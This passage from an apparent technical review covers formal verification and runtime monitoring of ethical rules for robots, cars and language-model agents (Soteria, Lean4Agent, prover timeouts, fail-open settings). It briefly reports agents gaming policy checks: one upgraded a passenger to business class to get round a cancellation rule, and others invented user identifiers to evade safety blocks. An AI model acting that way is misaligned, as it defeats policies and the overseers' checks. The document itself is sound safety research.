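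### Why the states multiply

The aircraft model was small because it had only a few plans with fixed labels. A model of a more general decision procedure has to cover every label its options could have.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used a model checker on a consequence engine, a component that simulates each action before a robot chooses one. They gave the engine four abstract actions and four possible outcomes: a person falls into a hole, the robot falls into the hole, a person is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. Any action could have any combination of these outcomes, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities for one action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. A fifth action would bring the total to more than a million. The model checker went through all the combinations and confirmed, for example, that the engine selects an action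 that lets a person fall only if every other action does too.

A later robot, described by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, compares its options two at a time. They used Asimov's three laws as a simple ethical code for testing, so the robot puts human safety first, then orders, then its own safety. They verified one property for each law on a four-core 3.4 GHz iMac with 8 GB of memory.

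| Tasks to choose from | States | Human safety | Obedience | Robot's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,192 | 43 s | 48 s | 52 s |
| 3 | 1,708,076 | 64 h 10 min | 72 h 33 min | 76 h 19 min |

One extra task multiplied the number of states by about 1,400 and the time by more than 5,000. A rough count of the inputs explains most of this increase. For any two tasks, the robot compares the danger to the person, the distance from its objective and the danger to itself, and each comparison has three possible results (better, worse or equal). It also compares movement times and waiting times, with two possible results each. One pair of tasks has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 108, combinations. Three tasks make three pairs and 108³, or about 1.26 million, combinations. Four tasks make six pairs and 108⁶, or about 1.6 trillion, combinations.

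Many of these combinations are impossible. If task A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A must be safer than C, but the first version of the model did not include this constraint. Bremner and colleagues stopped running that version after a week. The table's times for three tasks come from a second version, which includes the constraint. By the same rough count, the constraint removes about four fifths of the combinations.

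Three tasks may still be too few. Bremner and colleagues consider them sufficient for their set-up, but in one of their rescue experiments the robot compared five alternatives, or ten pairs. An ordinary mathematical argument would cover any number of tasks. If the comparison puts human safety first and the robot picks a task that no other task beats, then no other task can be safer for the person. The designer would still have to prove that the program chooses this way, but that proof would not get longer as tasks were added.

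### A traffic rule with a proof behind it

Road traffic rules suit this approach because many of them concern distances and speeds that a car can measure. A designer can state a rule in a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, define a monitor that checks whether the car follows it, and prove that the monitor never accepts an unsafe situation. Isabelle/HOL can then generate an ordinary program from the monitor's definition, and the car runs that program instead of the prover.

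For example, a rule might require a driver to leave enough room to avoid a collision if the car in front brakes hard. An obvious monitor calculates where each car would stop and accepts the gap if the rear car would stop behind the front one. Suppose both cars brake at the same moment, 3 metres apart. The rear car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car is travelling at 15 metres per second and can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared.

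1. The rear car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop.
2. The front car needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres and starts 3 metres ahead, so it stops at 25.5 metres.
3. The rear car would stop half a metre behind it, and the monitor accepts the gap.
4. But the rear car is faster at first. Before the speeds match, it would gain 5² / (2 × 3), or about 4.2, metres on the front car, so it hits the front car after about 0.8 seconds.

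Tests could easily miss this, because the monitor gives the right answer whenever the cars brake equally hard. An attempt to prove that an accepted gap never leads to a collision would fail, and the failure would lead the designer to the missing condition. If the cars' speeds match before either car stops, the corrected monitor also requires the gap to exceed the distance in step 4.

The proof may take a person days, but the monitor performs only about 20 arithmetic operations and comparisons. A processor that performs a billion operations per second would finish them in a fraction of a microsecond, excluding the time to read the sensors. The proof depends on the braking model. If the rear driver takes half a second to react, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow, and a monitor based on a model without that delay would accept gaps that are far too short.

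### Soteria: a proved plan and a monitored agent

The aircraft, the robot and the car all follow a fixed procedure. An agent built on a language model writes a new plan for each request, so nobody can prove the plan correct before the request arrives. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves each plan correct after the model writes it but before the agent carries it out. A monitor then checks each tool call, which is a message from the agent to an outside program such as a booking system.

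The rules are first-order formulas about the record of tool calls. One airline rule requires that, for every cancellation, there is an earlier check on the same reservation showing that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. Verification works like this:

1. The language model writes a plan as a set of steps with conditions, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it".
2. A program adds a log to the plan that records each call, its inputs and its result. The log exists only for the proof.
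3. At every point where the plan can end, the program adds a statement that the log obeys all the rules.
4. Dafny, an automated program verifier, tries to prove these statements for every path through the plan. It also tries to prove that the plan cannot get stuck and that every tool receives valid inputs.
5. If a proof fails, the language model receives the reason and revises the plan, up to eight times.

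If a plan leaves out the check for flown flights, its log contains a cancellation but no such check, so the proof fails before the agent acts on the reservation. Soteria does not allow loops in plans, which keeps the number of paths finite.

The agent may still depart from a proved plan, because the language model generates each call during the task. The monitor adds the proposed call to the real record and tests the relevant rules. The record contains actual values, so the monitor can look them up without a solver. A task in these tests could have at most 100 steps, so comparing every recorded call with every other would take at most 10,000 comparisons.

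He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: airline reservations, retail orders, and a mixed set of computer tasks called Toolathlon. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

| Benchmark | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without violations, no guardrail | Completed without violations, Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
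|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

Soteria had no violations with any model on any benchmark, but this is less impressive because the evaluation counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces. The gains in completed tasks are better evidence, since blocking calls alone would not produce them. On Toolathlon, however, if violations are ignored, the agent completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without a guardrail.

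The gains also depend on the model. In five airline runs with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria completed an average of 50.8 percent of tasks without violations. AgentSpec, a system that only monitors calls, completed 48.0 percent, and the confidence intervals overlap.

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. "Sub-plans" are standard procedures, such as issuing a refund, that the system proves once and then reuses.

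| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini, success | GPT-5.4-mini, violations | Gemini 3 Flash, success | Gemini 3 Flash, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Proof added | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Monitor added | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

The proof alone prevented only three violations with each model. The check at the moment of action, which takes little computation, accounted for most of the violations prevented, because an agent can ignore a plan even after its properties have been proved. Proving properties of a plan in advance still helps with duties that must be met later. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor cannot enforce this by blocking the write, but Dafny can prove that every successful path through the plan includes the later read.

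### Where Soteria's time goes

On the airline tasks, the planning stage took a median of 0.42 to 2.67 seconds per turn of the conversation, depending on the model, and the 99th percentile ranged from 4.67 to 7.95 seconds. Carrying out the plan took a median of 0.62 to 1.56 seconds per turn. The planning times presumably include both the language model's writing and Dafny's proofs, but He and colleagues do not report them separately. They allowed Dafny up to 10 seconds for each step of a plan.

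The monitor takes negligible time compared with the language model. The median step took about 1 second with the monitor running and about 2.5 seconds without it, because blocking a call avoids the further calls the agent would otherwise make to repair the mistake.

Translating the rules into formulas is separate work, done once for each set of policies. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. If the translation took four hours and the airline handled 10,000 requests before its policy changed, it would add about 1.4 seconds of human work per request. A hospital that revised its rules every week would spread the same hours over far fewer decisions.

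### What Lean4Agent proves

While Soteria proves properties of what an agent will do if it follows its plan, *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of the instructions themselves. Many agents follow a workflow, a fixed sequence of steps written in ordinary language. In Lean4Agent, a language model labels each step with what it needs and what it should produce. Lean, a proof assistant used mainly in mathematics, then checks that earlier steps supply everything each later step needs.

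In one faulty workflow, an agent had to confirm a software repair using evidence from an earlier step, but each step ran without access to the previous ones. Lean4Agent found this problem before anyone ran the workflow. In another faulty workflow, an agent had to judge each answer to a multiple-choice question independently, but it could see its earlier judgements when considering later answers.

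The proof assumes that the language model performs each step correctly whenever it has what it needs, which is a large assumption because agents often fail within a step. Still, across five language models, workflows that passed the check solved an average of 58.27 percent of a set of hard software problems, compared with 43.47 percent for workflows that failed it. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.60 and 27.53 percent.

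The workflows that passed might have been better written in other ways, so Wang and colleagues also repaired one of the failing software workflows by giving its steps access to earlier steps. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52 to 62 percent, which is good evidence that the missing information mattered, at least in that workflow.

### Company policies and ethical rules

These systems mostly enforce organisational policies or check that instructions are coherent. The airline's rules concern refunds, baggage and basic economy fares, and nobody would mistake them for a moral theory. Some ethical rules do have the same form, though. In Soteria's notation, in which ≺ means "happens before", the hospital's allergy rule could be written as:

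∀c: Give-Drug. ∃c′: Check-Allergy. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.patient = c.patient ∧ c′.drug = c.drug ∧ c′.result = "no allergy"

Before the agent gives a patient a drug, it must have checked that patient for an allergy to that drug and found none. Soteria's method should work as well for this rule as it does for cancellations. It should also work for duties to obtain consent, keep a record private or report a mistake, as long as a tool call shows whether the agent has done so.

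The doctrine of double effect is harder to check this way. A record of tool calls does not show what the agent intended or what would have happened without the harm, so another program would have to work these out first, as with SPINdle. Soteria's results therefore suggest that ethical rules about recorded actions can be checked with little computation, but they provide little evidence about principles that depend on intentions or counterfactuals.

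An agent can satisfy even a rule about recorded actions while defeating the rule's purpose. In one airline test without Soteria, an agent upgraded a passenger to business class so that it could cancel a booking that had not qualified for cancellation. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their two cancellation formulas would apparently accept it if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and confirmed that no flights had been flown. This resembles the taxi that delayed a pickup until the speed limit no longer applied.

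### A wrong translation passes just as easily

A prover works from the formulas it receives, so it will verify a mistranslated rule as readily as a correct one. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that translation into formulas is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations had the right meaning.

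Language models do better on smaller translation tasks. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 labels that a language model had attached to workflow steps and found 36 errors, a rate of 2.47 percent. Correcting them did not change any workflow's result. But most of the errors made a requirement too weak, which is more dangerous for an ethical rule than making it too strict, because an overly strict check at least causes a visible refusal. The risk also grows with the number of rules. If each of 24 rules independently had a 2.47 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 45 percent.

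People make these mistakes too. He and colleagues found wrong and missing formulas while auditing their results, after the clause-by-clause review. A clearer example comes from the 2013 aircraft study, in a scenario where the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The text gives damage to the aircraft rank 1 and collision with a manned aircraft rank 4, but the program listing reverses this order. The study defines higher numbers as worse, so an agent using the listing's ranks would protect itself and continue towards the manned aircraft. The text reports that the agent turned left, so the listing is probably a slip or uses an older convention. But a model checker given properties based on the reversed ranks would have confirmed that the agent obeyed its policy.

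A designer can catch some of these errors by examining the behaviour a policy produces. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes model checking a set of landing plans in every combination. This confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. Someone who knows nothing about logic can judge whether that behaviour is right. If the ranks had been reversed, the check would have shown the aircraft choosing a road over an empty field.

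### Whether AI-written proofs reduce the cost

AI systems can now write formal proofs of difficult theorems. Wang and colleagues cite recent work that uses Lean to verify algorithms and programs. How much AI-written proofs help with ethical checks depends on which part of the work is slow.

The benefit should be greatest where the current method goes through cases one by one. Bremner and colleagues' check with three tasks took 64 to 76 hours per property, and adding a fourth task would probably have made it infeasible. A general proof that the robot always picks the best task would replace all these runs and cover any number of tasks. Bremner and colleagues had already written informal proofs that their comparisons are consistent, and an AI prover would be well suited to turning these into formal proofs. Lean or Isabelle would then check the result, so nobody would have to trust the AI's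 reasoning.

Proving in advance that a check is unnecessary saves less time per decision when the check is already fast, so the system must make more decisions before the proof saves time overall. Suppose the proof takes an hour. Skipping the check would save that hour after 1,000 decisions if the check took ShadowProver 3.6 seconds, as in the marketplace example about honesty, but only after about 3.3 million if it took SPINdle 1.1 milliseconds, as in Pac-Man.

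A stronger prover would not have helped Soteria much, because with sub-plans Dafny verified 65 of the 68 plans in one airline test, and the other three failed because of syntax errors. The ETHAN properties each took less than half a minute to prove. In both cases, writing the right rules probably took much more work than proving them.

AI systems could also help with the rules themselves, for instance by searching for cases where a formula and the original policy disagree, but somebody still has to decide which is right.

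### Situations outside the model

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's robot study shows that a property proved for a model may not hold for physical robots. Their model placed a robot, two people and a hole on a five-by-five grid. In the model, the first person never fell into the hole and the second fell 71.9 percent of the time, so the robot always saved at least one. In earlier experiments with physical robots, two of which stood in for the people, the rescuing robot saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent. The model was much cruder than the real arena. For example, the simulated robot could reach any square in a single step.

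The proofs also assume that the agent's information is correct. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". An ETHAN agent that wrongly believes a field is empty will land on the people in it without violating any verified property. If the planner fails to label a plan as dangerous to people, the property about that danger holds trivially, because the agent never learns that the plan violates anything. In the 2013 study, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario, so wrong labels were not a concern.

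Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found the same pattern in other ethical systems, whose published tests either used very simple ways of gathering evidence or supplied it ready-made. Proving that a system gathers its evidence correctly is much harder, particularly when a neural network interprets camera images. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes full formal verification as unrealistic for complete, complex systems and recommends combining proofs of some parts with tests of the whole.

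A machine can at least check whether it is still in a situation the proof covers. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which the designer writes the assumptions once, and a program turns them into both the model for the model checker and a monitor for the finished machine. If the robot's comparisons stopped being consistent, the monitor would report that the robot was operating outside what had been verified. The robot would then need a fallback, such as a safe default action or a prover that can work out the new case while the robot waits.

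## Whether a check can finish before the machine must act

A machine works in real time if its designers can guarantee that it responds before a fixed deadline, even in the slowest case. A low average is not enough, because the slowest case can take much longer. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that checks the tool calls of language-model agents. Simple checks settle most calls within a few milliseconds, and a second language model judges the remaining 3.1 percent, taking an average of 1.2 seconds for each. A typical task contains two calls, so checking adds an average of only 0.073 seconds per task. But when both calls go to the second model, the agent waits about 2.4 seconds, more than 30 times as long.

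Timing tests can't guarantee that a check will finish by a deadline. In the Pac-Man tests, SPINdle's ordinary check took 1.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 97, but another check could take longer. Engineers who need a guarantee prove an upper bound on the time. *PROVE-RT* (2026) uses language models to turn results about worst-case timing into machine-checked proofs. In one example, if each attempt at a task needs at most W seconds and each retry adds a delay of R, a task with k retries needs at most W + k(R + W) seconds. The same formula applies to an ethical gate that blocks an action and asks the planner for another one. With at most 0.5 seconds per check, 0.2 seconds per new plan and three blocked actions, the decision takes at most 0.5 + 3 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 2.6 seconds.

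A prover for full first-order logic has no value for W in the formula unless the designer imposes a time limit. The limit guarantees that the prover stops in time, but not that it finds an answer.

### Deadlines and measured times

A car controller that adjusts the steering and brakes 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds per cycle. In an emergency, the deadline depends on speed and distance. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If a person steps out 30 metres ahead, the car has 18 metres to spare, which gives it 1.3 seconds to recognise the person, check its options and choose one.

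Software agents usually have longer. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can attach their own checks to tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code by default waits up to 600 seconds for a check that runs an ordinary program, 30 seconds for one that puts a single question to a language model, and 60 seconds for one that uses a second agent. Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers, has a stricter limit. According to SUSE's documentation, a policy check on a proposed change has 10 seconds by default, and administrators can choose any limit from 1 to 30 seconds. Users may want an answer much sooner than these limits require.

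In the 2017 trolley tests, simulating the outcomes of the switch problem and checking the first four conditions of the doctrine of double effect took at most 2.77 seconds in total. The counterfactual condition, which the researchers timed in a separate paper, adds about 9.2 seconds, bringing the full check to about 11.9 seconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 38 metres in 2.77 seconds and 165 metres in 11.9 seconds.

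| Decision | Time available | Basis | Four conditions (2.77 s) | All five (11.9 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle of a car's controller | 0.05 s | Assumes 20 cycles a second | Too slow | Too slow |
| Braking for a person 30 m ahead | 1.3 s | Calculated for 50 km/h | Too slow | Too slow |
| Care robot's reply to a patient | 2 s | Assumed | Too slow | Too slow |
| Change to a Kubernetes system | 10 s | Default given by SUSE | In time | Too slow |
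| Routine check of a prescription | 5 min | Assumed | In time | In time |
| Coding agent's tool call | 10 min | Default given by Anthropic for programs | In time | In time |
| Decision on a benefit claim | 1 day | Assumed | In time | In time |

A two-second limit may be too strict for a care robot facing a moral question. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* cites a 2014 study by Migliore and colleagues in which people also took longer to respond to situations with moral content. A patient might accept a pause before a difficult answer, but probably not a 12-second one.

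In the trolley problem, the machine must act before the trolley reaches the switch, three moments after the start. If a moment lasted one second, a check of the first four conditions that began at the start would finish about a quarter of a second before the trolley reached the switch. A check of all five would finish almost seven seconds after the trolley reached the second person.

The trolley moves while the prover runs, so a verdict about throwing the switch "now" is out of date by the time the prover finishes. The agent should check at moment 0 whether it may throw the switch at moment 3. The formal conditions allow this because they take the time of the action as an input.

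These totals could be too high or too low for a machine built today. The software is old, and the two papers may have used different, unnamed computers. Running every part of the check in parallel would cut the time to about 1.1 seconds for the first four conditions, the time of the slowest simulation, and to about 8.4 seconds for all five. But the trolley scenarios are tiny, with about 39 formulas, and the times exclude perceiving and encoding the scene. A language model could take several seconds for the encoding alone, as it did in the system for judging syllogisms.

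Newer provers are more powerful but not necessarily faster. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) reports that language models on an Nvidia H100 processor produced a proof attempt every 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, or every 7 to 10 seconds if they first reasoned in ordinary language. Checking each attempt took about another second. These seem to be averages over a large batch, so a single attempt could take longer, and the first attempt may fail. *ProofCoder* (2026) allowed AI agents up to 30 minutes for each lemma in a software proof. Both projects aimed to prove as many theorems as possible, so a prover built for short ethical queries might be faster.

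Checks on current agents are hard to compare because few developers publish suitable figures. Dantas and colleagues examined six systems that enforce rules on language-model agents and found a delay in milliseconds reported for only one. None of the 38 studies in their review measured how much checking lengthened a whole task.

### How far faster hardware helps

To fit into a 50-millisecond cycle, the check of the first four conditions would have to run about 55 times faster, and the check of all five about 240 times faster. Better hardware and software might achieve that for the trolley problem, but how much they would help with larger problems depends on how running time grows with the size of the problem. The table shows how many rules or premises a faster machine could handle in the same time, starting from 50 rules if running time grows linearly, or from 15 premises if it doubles with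 each added premise.

| Speed of the computer | Linear growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 rules | 15 premises |
| 10 times faster | 500 rules | 18 premises |
| 1,000 times faster | 50,000 rules | About 25 premises |
| 1 million times faster | 50 million rules | About 35 premises |

A faster computer does not shorten a fixed time limit, such as the limit δ on each consistency test in the program for counterfactuals. If δ is one second and the search would never end on its own, the test takes one second on any computer. The designer can lower δ when the hardware improves, but someone has to decide by how much.

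### When time runs out

F2 and F3a require proofs, so if the prover runs out of time, they fail and the gate blocks the action. F1 ("the action is not forbidden") and F3b ("the agent intends no bad effect") hold only when no proof of the opposite exists. If a program treats "no proof yet" as "no proof exists", both pass when time runs out.

F4 can have the same weakness, even though it is written as something to prove. It tests whether the good effect would fail to occur without the things involved in the harm. A program could conclude that the harm is not a means to the good effect just because it found no proof of that failure in time. Requiring a proof that the good effect would still occur without those things would be safer.

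Suppose a hospital robot has orders to give Augmentin to two patients, p and q. Γ contains enough rules and facts to prove that p must not have it, because p is allergic to penicillins. Patient q has no allergies, and nothing in Γ forbids giving q the drug. Γ also contains the rule that every order has an earlier order authorising it. The prover keeps deriving earlier orders while it looks for a prohibition, so it takes 1.4 seconds to find the proof about p.

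| Time limit | Patient p | Patient q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Timeout | Timeout |
| 2 seconds | Proof that the drug is forbidden | Timeout |
| 1 hour | Proof that the drug is forbidden | Timeout |

With a one-second limit, the searches for p and q both time out, so the results look the same. If the gate treats a timeout as "not forbidden", p gets a drug that could be fatal. A two-second limit protects p, but another patient's proof might take three seconds. No limit is long enough to clear q, because the search for q never ends.

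The gate can treat every timeout as a prohibition, but this is cautious only if doing nothing is safe. Blocking the drug protects p but denies it to q. That may be acceptable if q has a mild infection, but the delay could be fatal if the infection is dangerous. In the trolley problem, blocking the switch leaves two people to die.

Some deployed systems let their users choose what happens when a check does not finish in time. When a Kubernetes check times out, the failure policy determines whether the system ignores the check or rejects the request. Claude Code has a similar setting for checks that fail, and it continues with the action by default if the check was sent to a web address. This default is dangerous for a check that enforces an ethical prohibition, though it may suit a check on code formatting.

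Blocking can also lead a software agent to misbehave in other ways. In one study reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, a safety system stopped up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get around the blocks. The study tested only two fairly small models, and nobody has replicated its exact figures, so the problem may be less severe in other agents. Still, a gate should give the agent a permissible way to continue, or at least a way to ask for help.

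For q, a model finder running in parallel with the prover could settle F1 before the limit by finding a situation in which all the premises are true and the drug is not forbidden. But if Γ also includes the premises that "earlier" is transitive and that nothing is earlier than itself, any such situation must contain an infinite chain of orders, and a program that searches only finite situations will never find it. The designer could drop "earlier" from the rule and say that the hospital's standing order authorises itself. A small model would then exist, although the prover might still run for ever.

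**Using a decidable logic.** Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks a language model's answers against a company's rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes if-then rules about yes-or-no values, numbers and fixed categories. Such rules are decidable if their arithmetic is simple. The service distinguishes several outcomes that a gate might otherwise treat as the same:

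| Result | Meaning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows | Use the answer |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | Block or rewrite the answer |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Ask for the missing facts |
| Impossible | The facts or the rules contradict one another | Correct the facts or the rules |
| Too complex | The input exceeds the service's capacity | Shorten the input or simplify the rules |

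A gate that treats every failed proof as "no proof" does not distinguish "satisfiable" from "too complex". "Satisfiable" means the solver has found situations in which the claim is true and others in which it is false, while "too complex" means it has established nothing. The "impossible" result also guards against contradictory premises.

A theorem prover can take too long to answer even when the problem is decidable. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* defines input as "too complex" when it contains more information than the service can process within its latency limits. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, each additional variable adds to the delay, and exponents or irrational numbers can cause a timeout. The service only reports its findings, so the application has to decide whether to block an answer.

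The machine can start a safe fallback action before the search ends. If a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour begins to brake gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it will slow to about 20 kilometres per hour after 2.77 seconds and stop after 4.6 seconds. The prover can keep searching while the car slows. But the designer has to establish in advance where the fallback is safe. Stopping would be unsafe for a car on a level crossing or a surgical robot in the middle of a cut.

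A designer can combine these remedies. A quick rule check can settle the easy cases, and a prover and a model finder can work on the rest until the deadline. Only the fallback ensures that the machine has something acceptable to do if neither finishes in time, so the designer should choose it first.

### How long to keep searching

A fixed time limit can waste time on hopeless searches and cut off useful ones. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) extended the limit in steps, up to 1,200 seconds. A robot comparing ten actions could similarly give each check 0.1 seconds, then give the unfinished ones 0.2 seconds, and so on. It would settle the easy cases without first waiting for a hard one. But this method doesn't account for how much harm a delay causes.

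*Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein 2013, first presented in 1995) describes a way to decide how long a theorem prover should search. Before the search has finished, the method estimates how likely a goal is to follow from the premises, then compares the benefit of searching further with the loss from waiting.

Their prover converts the premises and the negated goal into clauses, then forms paths by picking one statement from each clause. A path is closed if it contains both a statement and its negation, and open otherwise. The goal follows from the premises if every path is closed. An open path shows that the goal does not follow, because it describes a situation in which the premises are true and the goal is false.

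With 20 clauses of three statements each, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, paths. If the first five picks contradict one another, the prover can rule out in one step all 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, paths that begin with those picks. It can therefore track the share of paths it has ruled out.

Let w mean that the goal follows, and S that the prover has searched a given share of the paths without finding an open one. Bayes' rule then gives:

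p(w | S) = p(w) / [p(w) + p(S | ¬w) × (1 − p(w))]

Horvitz and Klein tested 750 random problems, and the goal followed in 30 percent of them. In 20 percent of the others, the prover had found no open path after 40 percent of the search. If the prover has found no open path by that point, the probability that the goal follows is therefore 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.68. When the prover first sorted the statements within each clause, it found open paths sooner, so finding none after the same amount of search raised the probability to 0.84.

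For an ethical gate, w could mean "giving this drug is forbidden". The longer this prover searches without finding an open path, the more likely it is that the drug is forbidden, so permitting it at the time limit would go against the evidence. With a prover that looks directly for a proof of the prohibition, a long search without success usually suggests that the drug is not forbidden. The designer therefore has to know what the prover was looking for before deciding how to interpret a timeout.

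The next step is to decide what to do at a given probability. Suppose withholding a permitted drug costs 10 units of harm, giving a forbidden one costs 100, and the correct choice costs nothing. The robot should withhold the drug if the probability of a prohibition is above 10 / (10 + 100), or about 0.09. With the figures from the experiment, it can compare acting immediately with searching 40 percent of the paths first:

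1. If it acts immediately, it withholds the drug, since 0.3 is above 0.09. The drug is permitted with probability 0.7, so the expected cost is 7 units.
2. If it searches first, it finds an open path with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. It then gives the drug, which costs nothing.
3. Otherwise, with probability 0.44, it withholds the drug. The probability that the drug was permitted is now 0.32, so this outcome adds 0.44 × 0.32 × 10, or about 1.4 units, to the expected cost.
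4. Searching first therefore saves about 5.6 units. If each second of delay costs one unit, the search is worthwhile if it takes less than 5.6 seconds.

The robot can repeat the comparison as it searches and stop when more searching is no longer worth the delay. If it looks only one path ahead, it may stop too early, because checking one more path may be nearly worthless even when checking a million would be valuable. Horvitz and Klein therefore also give a formula for longer searches. The comparison has to be quick, or designers have to work out much of it in advance. An earlier system, Protos, used the same approach for probability calculations in emergency and intensive-care medicine, acting once further calculation had no net benefit.

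The experiment is far from a real ethical check. Its problems were random and used only four basic statements, so checking 16 combinations of true and false would have settled each one. The method also depends on knowing the size of the search. In first-order logic, the search space can grow while the prover is working, and it is hard to tell how close a resolution prover is to finishing. The method therefore can't be applied directly to ShadowProver.

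A designer could instead treat elapsed time as evidence. Suppose that 10 percent of a hospital's past queries concerned forbidden drugs, and the prover found 95 percent of those prohibitions within half a second. If half a second passes without a proof, the probability of a prohibition falls from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. With the losses assumed above, the robot should then give the drug. This is a better reason for permitting an action after a timeout than assuming that no proof exists. But the estimate is reliable only if the new query resembles the old ones, and an unusual case may need a long proof.

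Many people who believe in absolute prohibitions would also object on ethical grounds, because the calculation requires a number for how bad it is to break one, and they would refuse to give it. The worse it is judged to give a forbidden drug, the closer the threshold of 0.09 falls to zero. For someone who regards the violation as infinitely bad, the method reduces to blocking by default, and the robot withholds the drug unless it can establish that no prohibition follows.

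### Live proof and proof in advance

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose two uses for their formalisation of the doctrine of double effect. Designers can build a system that complies with the doctrine from the start, or add a layer that checks an existing system against it. They compare this layer to a software verifier, which can check a program before it runs or while it is running.

They also show how to state a more general property, that an agent complies with the doctrine in a given situation whatever it does and whenever it acts, which a designer could try to prove before deployment. But the version of DCEC they use cannot express that the agent complies in every situation, because that would require quantifying over formulas, so an advance proof covers only the situations that somebody has written down.

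The best argument for live proof is that a prover can reason about a combination of facts that nobody foresaw, without new programming. Live proof also uses the current facts and rules, so a change in policy takes effect at the next decision. However, the prover is least dependable in unforeseen situations, because the premises are most likely to be incomplete and past running times are least useful for predicting how long a proof will take.

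Predicting a violation earlier can give a prover more time. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, a system that learns from past runs how likely an agent is to break a rule soon. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, with no false alarms. The full trolley check takes 11.9 seconds, so it would finish within the longest of those warnings, but not if a person stepped into the road 1.3 seconds before the car had to brake.

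The same review suggests that designers set a maximum delay and a minimum share of the safety rules that a system must be able to express. From the systems that meet both limits, they should choose the one that completes the most tasks safely. A 50-millisecond limit would exclude a DCEC prover as slow as the one in the trolley tests, however well it represents intentions, but under a ten-minute limit the ability to represent intentions could determine which system is chosen.

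For cars and other fast-moving machines, there is a strong case for using provers only in design and audit. A monitor proved correct in advance can enforce rules about distances and speeds, and a fallback can cover some situations outside the monitor's model. Running a prover before each action makes more sense for prescriptions, benefit decisions and tool calls that are hard to undo, because the machine can usually delay the action and refer an unresolved case to a person. But at 2.77 seconds per check, an agent that makes 100 tool calls would spend about 4.6 minutes on checks, so it may be better to reserve the full check for calls with serious consequences.

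Audits allow the most time for a check. After an accident, an investigator can run a prover on one decision for a week and add facts that the machine did not have at the time. If the prover finds no proof of a prohibition in that week, the action may still have been prohibited, so the investigator needs a model to show that no prohibition follows.
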